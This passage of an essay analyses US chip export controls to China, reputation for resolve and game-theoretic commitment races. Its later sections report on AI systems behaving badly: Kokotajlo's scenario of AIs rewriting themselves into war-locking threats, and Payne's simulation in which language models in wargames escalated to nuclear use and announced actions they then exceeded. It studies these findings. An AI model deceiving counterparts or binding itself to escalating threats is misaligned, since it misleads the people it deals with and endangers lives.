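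The rule could still become a useful bargaining chip. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Blackwells abroad have more reason to want H200s at home, which makes H200 licenses more valuable. Commerce will accept comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterward. If it softens the rule soon after a Chinese concession, that would be evidence that the rule was used for bargaining. If it lets the February deadline pass and starts refusing licenses, Beijing should take the control more seriously.

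### Why a statute would bind more

Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining describes a government whose law limits what its negotiators can accept. If the legislature clearly won't meet to change the law in time, the negotiators have a firm position that the other side can see. An American president who can reverse a chip control on his own doesn't have this advantage. If Congress had written the control into law, he could truthfully tell Xi that he had no power to trade it away.

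Congress has come close to legislating on chip controls before. In October 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act would have restricted the administration's freedom to change chip controls, but Congress left it out of the final bill. The House also passed a bill restricting remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the restriction eventually came through an agency rule.

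In July 2026, lawmakers added three chip measures to the following year's defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the measures, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Spy allegations about Nvidia then improved the bills' chances, as Reuters had anticipated (2026, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott became the only lawmaker whose approval the measures still needed to join the bill. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of December 4, the act was not yet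 law.

The table compares it with the earlier controls.

| Control | Legal form | Who can lift it | Stated terms for China | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment, October 2022 | Agency rule | The executive | None | Tightened in 2023 and 2024; partly loosened in 2026 |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Agency rule | The executive | None | No enforcement; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
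| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Notice to Nvidia | The executive | None at first; officials later cited magnets | Licenses from August 2025 |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Agency rule | The executive | None at first; later, suspending the October mineral controls | One-year suspension from November 2025 |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Agency rule | The executive | None | In force, with comments open |
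| AI Overwatch Act | Statute, if it passes | Congress, during the ban | None; the ban lasts at least 18 months | Awaiting passage |

Attaching the measures to the defense bill makes them harder to stop. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and when Trump vetoed it in December 2020, both houses overrode him. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that this time he may have to bargain. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit. If they are right, a statute would impose limits that the executive branch doesn't want.

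A statute banning chip exports might fail to bind a president, because the executive branch has to enforce it. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business by January 19, 2025, or see the app banned in the country. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and postponed the deadline several times during trade talks with China. China's government saw an American president bargain over a law that was already in force. A chip ban might be harder to ignore, since exporters would risk prosecution under a later administration, but they would still be tempted to sell if the White House promised not to enforce the ban.

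If the ban became law in December 2026 and lasted exactly 18 months, it would end in June 2028. Beijing could wait until then, and Blackwell would be an old design by that time. In the meantime, the United States could not trade the ban for something it valued more, such as a limit on dangerous AI research. Congress could add a waiver for such a trade, but a broad waiver would restore the president's power to allow sales.

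### How controls lose force

Export controls give the target country a reason to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes China responding to the equipment controls by supporting research, building more facilities and funding its own toolmakers. It acknowledges that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

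In August 2025, Fortune reported that first-half revenue at the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon had risen 4,300%. The H20 restriction began only in April, so the figure includes months before it took effect. The percentage is also large partly because Cambricon started from very low sales. The increase shows strong demand for Chinese chips, but not how well they replace American ones.

How quickly export controls weaken depends on China's demand for computing power as well as its domestic supply. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and can get 20 from domestic chips, so the controls deny them 80% of what they want. If domestic supply doubles and demand stays the same, the controls deny them 60%. If demand also doubles, the share denied remains 80%. Chinese production therefore has to grow faster than demand before the controls lose much of their effect, and the AI industry's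 demand has been growing very quickly.

Policy reversals speed up China's switch to domestic chips, even when they loosen the controls. Suppose a Chinese company values a data center full of American chips at 100 and one full of Chinese chips at 75. If Washington cut off supplies partway through construction, the company would lose 100 from the delay, so it should choose Chinese chips if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 25%. It would have to buy Chinese chips under a permanent ban, and it would keep buying American ones if the supply were reliable. A policy that changes every few months lets some chips through while giving customers a reason to leave, which weakens the controls both as a commitment and as a bargaining chip.

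China's leverage from rare earths also shrinks as the United States develops its own supply. After the shortages began in 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for its output. New refineries take years to build, so China's leverage will probably last for some time. But each government knows that its leverage is shrinking, and might prefer to use it while the other side still needs its exports.

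## Reputation for resolve and the links between one commitment and another

Washington's trades over chip controls matter far more if Beijing treats them as evidence of how the United States behaves under pressure. A government has a reputation for resolve when others predict from its past actions that it will run risks rather than yield. Many Cold War strategists thought this reputation was worth fighting for, even in places that had little value in themselves, and political scientists have argued ever since about whether they were right.

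### Why one commitment may depend on another

Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that the United States had commitments in many places mainly because its threats were interdependent. It had to react in one place so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. He thought its reputation mattered most with Soviet and Chinese leaders. If it helped India against China, for example, it would be doing so to keep a general pledge to restrain China, not because it owed India help.

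Schelling illustrated how a concession can mislead by imagining that the United States let the Soviets have California, then attacked in full force when they tried to take Texas. He joked that the Soviets could "sue for breach of promise", because the Americans, by giving up California, had virtually told them they could have Texas too.

This gives a government a reason to fight over small stakes. Suppose it would lose 1 by giving way in a minor dispute and 5 by resisting. It also has ten other commitments, each with a 10% chance of being challenged, and it would lose 10 from each challenge. If giving way doubled that chance, the expected loss elsewhere would rise by 10, so the government should resist. But if the chance were only 1%, doubling it would add just 1 to the expected loss, and the government should give way. In a 1965 memo, a Pentagon official gave reputation as 70% of the reason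 for staying in Vietnam, according to War on the Rocks.

A government can also create links on purpose to strengthen a threat. In October 1962, Kennedy announced that the United States would treat a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate fully. Schelling thought this threat probably contradicted Kennedy's own policy of proportionate responses, but that announcing it must have made full retaliation somewhat more likely.

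Links of this kind commit a leader to a threat by making it worse to back down. With the payoffs in the table for chicken, a leader whose threat has failed would rather lose 10 by backing down than 100 by attacking. Suppose the leader has publicly tied the threat to four other commitments, and a retreat would reduce the value of each by 25. The leader would then lose 110 by backing down, so attacking would be the better choice.

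A link between commitments can make a threat credible even if only the threatener believes in it. When North Korea attacked South Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, quoted in Appel's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013), thinks such worries were often mistaken. But a rival who knew that Acheson believed this should have expected the United States to fight, whether or not he was right.

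### The evidence against reputation

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), tested deterrence theory against social psychology in a series of crises before World War I and concluded that reputation is not worth fighting for. In his psychological theory, people explain an adversary's unwelcome behavior by its character and its welcome behavior by circumstances. If a state stands firm, its adversaries conclude that it is stubborn. If it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice that time, and don't count on it backing down again. A state can therefore gain a reputation for resolve with its adversaries, but it doesn't lose one by retreating.

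Daryl Press examined whether leaders judge a threat by what the threatener has done before or by its current power and interests. From 1958 to 1962, the Soviets repeatedly made threats over Berlin and Cuba and then backed down. Press's *What causes credibility* uses American and British archives to show that Soviet credibility nevertheless grew among American and British officials during those years. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) found a similar pattern in 1930s Germany, where leaders took British and French threats seriously only while the Allies had the military advantage. Press's 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*, covers both sets of crises.

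### The evidence for it

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo think Mercer and Press looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), they argue that a state's past actions are evidence of its interests, so it makes little sense to treat reputation and interests as rival explanations. Officials may also have taken past actions into account before a crisis begins, and then discuss only new information during it.

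Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would not respond with force, because it had preferred deals since the Suez crisis of 1956 and had recently made one over Rhodesia. Argentine officials discussed these precedents before the invasion. Someone who studied only the records of the crisis would have found no direct sign that the precedents mattered.

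Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined whether countries that back down face more challenges later. They used data on 2,332 militarized incidents, from threats of force to wars, between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Some countries get into more disputes than others, and controlling for this reduced the figure to a little over two. Standing firm also helped, as a country without a military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

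The effect was weaker among countries that had not been the opponent in the earlier dispute, which were about 60% more likely to challenge a country that had yielded. The type of dispute mattered even more. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge over 15 times as likely, though part of this may come from quarrels that the concession failed to settle. Yielding over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

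These results are hard to reconcile with the view that backing down does a country no harm, but they don't prove that reputation caused the challenges. A weakness that rivals can see but the statistics don't measure might lead a country both to yield and to face challenges later. The pattern persisted when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between pairs as the explanation, but not a weakness that developed recently.

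Yarhi-Milo's essay *The Credibility Trap* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) describes recent research as a middle path between those who think credibility is everything and those who think it doesn't matter.

### Whether reputation belongs to the state or the leader

Experiments can vary a country's past while keeping everything else the same. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve*, asked Americans to judge two unnamed countries in a crisis and varied many of the countries' features at once. Respondents paid attention to past behavior, but also to capabilities, stakes and costly signals.

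In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether a reputation survives a change of leader. In their first experiment, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether it had the same leader then, and whether that leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little. Respondents put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 80% if it had stood firm before and 35% if it had backed down.

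Much of this gap remained when A had a new leader, so the country itself had a reputation. Keeping the same leader widened the gap by 24 percentage points if the leader controlled foreign policy and by 16 if the leader had little influence. In a second experiment, which used a realistic crisis between the United States and Iran, past behavior raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader added 11 points to this effect if the leader was influential and 5 if not.

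Neither experiment included a country with no record, so they can't show whether backing down harmed a reputation or standing firm improved it, and Mercer's theory allows for the second. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistics are better evidence on this point because they compare countries that yielded with countries that did not.

Danielle Lupton puts more weight on leaders in her 2020 book *Reputation for Resolve*, which Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Roundtable Review 14-12*. Her survey experiments suggest that a new leader's conduct strongly affects how others judge that leader, whatever the predecessor's reputation. First impressions matter most and are hard to change, and firm statements lose value if weak behavior follows. She also found that Khrushchev judged Eisenhower and Kennedy differently and responded to both their words and their actions. One reviewer, Kathleen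 Powers, objected that adversaries may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, by contrast, found that a country's bad record had about the same effect after the responsible leader left office as before. It seems most likely that states and leaders both have reputations, and that a leader's own record counts for more when the leader controls the decision.

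How much reputation matters may also depend on who is judging. *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with over 250 American national security officials, in which diplomats gave more weight to reputation and military officials gave more weight to capabilities. If Chinese officials are similar, the foreign ministry might draw lessons about resolve from a chip sale while the army ignores it.

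### What makes an inference stronger or weaker

This research suggests that a government's behavior in one dispute is a better guide to its behavior in another if the same person decides, the stakes are similar, and the government backed down from a clear public threat. The evidence on public threats is the most mixed, since the Soviets remained credible over Berlin after years of threats they didn't carry out. Past behavior is a weaker guide if the government had an unusual reason to yield, or if the next dispute calls for a different kind of action.

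Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings*, use a 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines to argue that military resolve and economic resolve need to be measured separately. China kept its navy away from the standoff, which was over a disputed atoll called Scarborough Shoal, but it applied economic and political pressure for three months and took control of the shoal. An observer who saw only that China avoided force would have underestimated its resolve.

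The table applies these criteria to AI. The ratings are judgments.

| What happened, or might | What a rival might infer it about | Same decision-maker? | Similar stakes? | Public threat or promise abandoned? | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington loosens chip controls | Other chip controls | Yes, under Trump | Yes | No; it lifted a restriction | Fairly strong |
| Washington loosens chip controls | A red line on superintelligence | Yes, under Trump | No | No | Weak, unless it shows how Washington sees the danger |
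| Washington fails to defend Taiwan | A red line on superintelligence | Depends on the president | Partly; both risk war with China | Partly; the policy is ambiguous | Fairly strong |
| An American company breaks a safety pledge | An American threat of force | No | No | Yes, but by the company | Very weak |
| An American company breaks a safety pledge | An American promise to limit AI | Only if the government backed the pledge | Yes | Yes, but by the company | Moderate |

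### Chip sales and a red line on superintelligence

Beijing can reasonably use the H20 and H200 decisions to predict how Washington will handle the next export control, but it has much less reason to use them to predict whether Washington would sabotage a Chinese AI project. Selling chips is a commercial decision with some risk to security, while enforcing a red line could start a war. If yielding over trade or policy is weak evidence that a state will yield over territory, a concession on chips is probably weak evidence about its willingness to use force.

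Beijing may also explain the reversals by circumstances, as Mercer's theory predicts. American factories needed Chinese magnets, so Washington gave way. But China could withhold minerals again during a crisis over superintelligence. Beijing could expect the same pressure to work even if it did not think Americans were weak-willed.

The chip sales may reveal more about what Washington fears. A government that thought a Chinese superintelligence would end its independence would be reluctant to sell China the hardware to build one. If Washington sold H200s and later declared a red line, Beijing could fairly ask what had changed. Washington could reasonably answer that it had kept tighter limits on more advanced chips, and perhaps that it had since learned more about the danger.

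Even a modest inference could matter if the threat was only just believable. Suppose Beijing sees a 30% chance that Washington would enforce a red line at the risk of war. It then decides that the chip sales were twice as likely under a government that would not enforce it as under one that would. The 30% falls to 17.6%, just below the roughly 18% at which Beijing should yield. If the sales were only 1.2 times as likely, the chance would fall to about 26%, and Beijing should still yield.

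Hostility may weaken this inference. In a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries, Chubb and colleagues found that people with negative feelings toward China thought it more resolved. Chinese officials who distrust the United States may likewise expect it to be stubborn, regardless of what it sells them. However, the survey shows only a correlation among ordinary citizens, and people might also dislike China because they think it won't compromise.

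A new president would inherit some of the distrust created under earlier ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* describes research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that polarization among the American public undermines foreign trust in the United States whichever party governs. Repeated changes to the chip rules could have a similar effect by making inconsistency look like a trait of the country rather than of one president.

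### How Taiwan links chips to a security commitment

Taiwan links the AI race to a possible war more directly than any reputation could, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly on the island. A Chinese blockade would cut off much of the hardware that American AI companies depend on. This gives the United States a larger interest in defending Taiwan, which should make its commitment more believable even under Press's theory.

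Two American policies weaken the link. Encouraging TSMC to build factories in the United States makes Taiwan's factories less essential. Export controls reduce what China would lose if a war destroyed Taiwan's factories, because Chinese companies already can't buy many of the chips made there.

Taiwan's leaders have deliberately tied the United States to their defense before. In the 1950s, Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese coast. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Schelling called the move shrewd. Taiwan could tie the United States to its defense in much the same way by keeping the most advanced chip production at home. It may want that tie more as its confidence in Washington falls. Surveys by Wang, Cheng and Hsiao support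 the view that Trump's transactional foreign policy has made people in Taiwan more skeptical of American reliability.

If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States did nothing, Beijing would learn something about American willingness to risk war with China. A red line on superintelligence requires that same willingness. Beijing would learn less than if Washington had broken a formal promise, because official American policy leaves open whether the United States would fight. The Atlantic Council warns that American deterrence needs credibility as well as military strength, and that it risks lacking credibility.

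The best recent test of such links, *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan* (Myrick and Wang 2026), found only part of the expected effect. It reports an experiment run in China in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Describing the American response as weak lowered respondents' opinion of American resolve but didn't change their attitudes toward Taiwan. The respondents were not the officials who would decide on an invasion, but the experiment shows that a rival can think less of a country's resolve without wanting to challenge it elsewhere. Beijing might likewise think less of American resolve because of events over Taiwan and still see no reason to cross a red line on AI.

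### Broken safety pledges by companies

Suppose an American AI company promises to stop training at a certain capability level, then reaches it and keeps training. The broken promise is weak evidence of whether the president would carry out a threat, because the company has no say in that decision. Renshon and colleagues expect reputations to attach most to whoever has the most influence over a decision.

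The broken pledge is better evidence of whether Washington could keep a promise to slow down, since it could keep one only by controlling its companies. If the president had endorsed the pledge and then ignored the violation, Beijing would also have evidence about the president. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' choices at home can affect their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. They don't discuss AI companies, but a decision not to enforce a safety pledge is a domestic choice of the kind they have in mind.

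A broken safety pledge could make a country's threat to race more believable. If its companies ignore their own safety limits, the country looks more likely to press on, though its promises of restraint lose credibility.

Washington would probably draw a stronger conclusion from a broken pledge by a Chinese company, because it would assume that Beijing could have stopped the company. But if the company had hidden its work from the government, Washington could mistake weak supervision for a decision by Beijing to race.

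### How a single shipment can acquire the stakes of the whole rivalry

Linking disputes is a natural response to salami tactics. No single shipment of chips is worth a crisis, but a government can resist each one if it treats a concession on the first as a concession on all the rest. But its rival may reason the same way, and then neither will be willing to yield, even over something trivial.

Suppose two governments quarrel over one shipment. Each would gain 1 by winning, lose 1 by yielding, and lose 20 in a clash. Their critical risk is 5%, so each should yield unless it is very sure that the other will. Now suppose the shipment is the same, but both come to see it as a test of the whole rivalry, so each would gain 15 by winning and lose 15 by yielding. Their critical risk rises to 75%, and the chance of a clash in the mixed equilibrium rises from 0.25% to about 56%.

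A government can also strengthen its rival's commitments by accident. Schelling complained that the West, by treating China as though it were a Soviet California, had obliged the Soviets to defend it as part of their homeland. He would have preferred to relieve them of that obligation. If American officials described every Chinese data center as part of a bid for world domination, they would make it harder for Beijing to give up even one.

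The location of a data center affects these links too. Schelling noted that an enemy might attack American missiles on ships at sea even if it would not dare attack them on American soil. An American data center in the Persian Gulf might similarly be a more tempting target than one in Texas, but an attack on it would be less likely to start a general war.

Leaders who have already backed down may be especially likely to fight over something small. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo recall that President Ford responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, to show resolve after Vietnam. They also cite Clare and Danilovic's finding that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down in one crisis were more likely to start another dispute. A president accused of weakness over H200 sales might take a stand over the next smuggled shipment, while Beijing,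 having seen the earlier sales, expected another concession.

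## What happens when both sides commit

A commitment wins a game of chicken only if the rival can still yield. If both sides have bound themselves, they collide even though each would rather have yielded, and this can happen without either being irrational.

The two sides may commit at the same time, before either can respond to the other's move. Or one may miss the other's signal. Suppose A commits, and B will yield if it notices but commit too if it doesn't. If the chance of B not noticing is *m*, A's average payoff is 10(1 − *m*) − 100*m*, or 10 − 110*m*. Committing is better for A than mutual restraint only if *m* is below about 9%. Finally, each side may expect the other's commitment to fail.

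### When commitments may fail

Suppose each side decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to try to commit. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a side whose attempt fails can still yield. If only one side succeeds, the other yields. If both succeed, they collide, and if neither does, both hold back. The average results below use the payoffs in the table for chicken.

| | B doesn't try | B tries |
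|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 0, 0 | −10*q*, +10*q* |
| **A tries** | +10*q*, −10*q* | −100*q*², −100*q*² |

If B doesn't try, A gains by trying. If B does try, A gets −10*q* by staying out and −100*q*² by trying, so trying is better when *q* is below 10%. Below that level, the choice of whether to commit is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by trying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had tried. With a *q* of 5%, they collide one time in 400 and each loses 0.25 on average.

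When *q* is above 10%, that choice is itself a game of chicken, because each side wants to be the only one that tries. In the mixed equilibrium, each side tries with probability 0.1/*q*, which is 20% if attempts succeed half the time and 10% if they always succeed. Either way, each side ends up committed 10% of the time, so the chance of a collision stays at 1%. More reliable ways of committing don't raise the risk, because both sides use them less often.

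This holds only if both sides know how reliable the other's commitments are. A's attempt matters only if it succeeds, in which case A wins if B's attempt fails and collides with B if it succeeds. Whether A should try therefore depends on B's chance of success. If each side puts the other's chance at 5% when it is 50%, both will try. They will collide 25% of the time, and each will lose 25 on average. Governments could easily make this mistake, because each knows its own political constraints well and may take the other's for posturing.

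### Models of simultaneous commitment

Economists have found similar problems in bargaining. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a model Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Two bargainers demand shares of something valuable at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose, and then decides whether to stand firm. When commitments are likely to hold, there is usually an equilibrium without conflict. But if the chance that they hold is low enough, every equilibrium includes some chance of conflict, because a bargainer can risk a large demand against a rival who will probably back down.

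Dutta reproduces this result in a simpler model, in which the penalty for backing down is either zero or larger than the whole prize. If the chance of the large penalty is 20%, there is an equilibrium in which each side demands 60% of the prize. They fail to agree 4% of the time, and each gets 48% on average instead of 50%.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model is more pessimistic. Each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, and a bargainer whose attempt fails has to back down. Both bargainers demand everything, so if attempts succeed 90% of the time, they clash 81% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that such clashes may be unavoidable when bargainers can commit only before they negotiate and can't be sure of succeeding. If one bargainer successfully commits to claiming everything, the other gets nothing whether or not it tries to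 commit too, so it might as well try in case its rival's attempt fails.

A side in a game of chicken has more reason to hold back, because colliding is much worse than yielding. Ellingsen and Miettinen's reasoning would apply fully to the AI rivalry only if a government thought losing was as bad as a collision, for example because it expected to lose its independence.

Dutta doubts that a real bargainer would have to back down with some fixed probability, whatever the other side did. In his own model, the loss from backing down varies continuously, and both sides learn it almost exactly before they decide whether to stand firm. If both would lose the same amount, conflict disappears. A bargainer who demands more leaves the rival less to accept, which makes the rival more likely to stand firm, so demanding too much backfires. By the same reasoning, a government that demanded an end to all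 of a rival's AI research would make the rival more likely to stand firm than if it objected only to fully autonomous research.

Commitments may also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers who can renew commitments that have lapsed. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

Participants in a laboratory experiment avoided most of this trouble. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other chose the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first simultaneously commit to a minimum share. The theory predicted that proposers would not commit and that responders would commit to 10 euros. Instead, both committed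 to about half, and almost every pair reached a deal in the late rounds. Agreement was less common in the version without commitments.

An equal split gave the participants an obvious outcome to agree on. Two governments that each want to be first to superintelligence don't have one, unless they see a way to share its benefits. A less encouraging experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, found that learning of the proposer's commitment didn't change how responders committed. The risk of a clash doesn't seem to have made them more careful.

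### The commitment race

If committing first is an advantage, each side has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when AI systems reason this way. His argument concerns agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not about whether a threat created those choices. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that commits early can therefore control how agents that commit later behave.

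"Early" here means before an agent has learned much about the others, regardless of clock time. An agent that learns what another has committed to will adapt to it and so lose its advantage. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit early, although all of them would benefit from learning more first.

A numerical example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that if a government commits now, there is a 5% chance that its rival can't meet its demand and they collide. Its average payoff would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If it studied the rival first, it could reduce that chance to 1% and raise its average payoff to 8.9. But if the rival committed in the meantime, the government would have to yield and get −10. It should commit now if it thinks the chance of that is more than about 23%. The rival can make the same calculation, and if both act on it at once, they collide.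 Accounting for that risk would make committing early less attractive, but each side might still underestimate it.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas to decide what counts as a fair division, so each classifies the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war, even though each adopted its rule as a defense and neither had war as a goal.

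Something similar could happen between governments. Washington might commit to resisting any limit that took away its lead in AI, and Beijing to resisting any limit that preserved that lead. Each could see its own position as purely defensive.

### Objections to the commitment race

One objection is that threats, surrender and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so advanced AI might avoid them too. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, which others might believe more readily than a person's promise. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to protect their reputations. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where they answer to no higher authority.

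Another objection is that sensible agents wouldn't reward whoever commits first. For example, B could yield to a committed rival only 90% of the time. If A committed, its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, which is worse than mutual restraint. B only has to refuse occasionally because collisions are so harmful.

But if A commits anyway, B loses 19 on average by following this policy, compared with 10 by yielding, so B will be tempted to drop the policy just when it needs it. The policy deters A only if B is bound to it and A knows this in advance. It is therefore a commitment too, and B has to make it early.

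In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving the more modest claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

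Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one, though by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. His argument also applies less to governments than to AI systems. A government can't rewrite its own motives, its commitments usually take time to arrange, and it has other disputes in which a reputation for bullying would hurt it. These differences shrink if a government delegates its threats to AI agents, and Hammond and colleagues warn that doing so could set off a commitment race.

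### Commitments that depend on one another

A side can also make its commitment depend on what the other side commits to. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation should deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if Britain orders retaliation. The prime minister then has to choose between provoking an attack and leaving Britain without a deterrent.

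If Britain could commit first, it could threaten to attack any enemy that ordered retaliation. Each enemy would then be better off not ordering it, and nobody would have to fight. Once all sides have committed, none of them has a decision left to make.

Commitments of this kind can also support restraint. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In such an equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move, and neither can gain by changing only its own program.

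In chicken, both sides could submit a program that holds back if the other's code is identical and presses on otherwise. Both then get 0. A side that switches to a different program gets −10 if that program holds back and −100 if it presses on, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game. But if the programs differ by even one character, both press on and collide. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early designs were brittle because they depended on exact matches. It also cites work by Kovarik and colleagues, who found that letting agents simulate each other can make them worse off by creating opportunities for new threats.

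Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation stable, even without matching programs, if each commits to cooperate only when the other does. But this may require them to reveal their strategies or source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes as potentially impractical. Governments would be especially reluctant to do so, though they might accept simpler conditional commitments to slow down.

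### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have not been able to watch governments exchange nuclear threats, so Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

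On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

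Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves, except in the column on announcements.

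| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% |

Gemini came closest to following the madman theory. In its reasoning, it treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns and described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait." It was also the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Opponents often doubted its announcements, and it won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. Claude did better with selective deception. When the stakes were low, its actions usually matched its announcements, but 60% to 70% of its more severe actions went further than it had announced.

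GPT-5.2 shows how a reputation can mislead when the stakes change. In games without a deadline, it reliably showed restraint, and its opponents took advantage of this. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it became far more aggressive. In one game, Gemini used GPT-5.2's record of restraint to predict that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

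Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, based on the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself. The two copies of Claude had high credibility with each other, and their game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were equally credible, but their game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility, and their game ended in nine turns. Differences between the models explain these results at least as well as credibility does.

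### What the simulation can show about governments

The rules encouraged escalation, since the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. The instructions also warned that backing down would cause allies to defect in one scenario, and that defeat would end the country's independence in another. The models' refusal to make concessions may therefore reflect the game as much as any tendency of their own.

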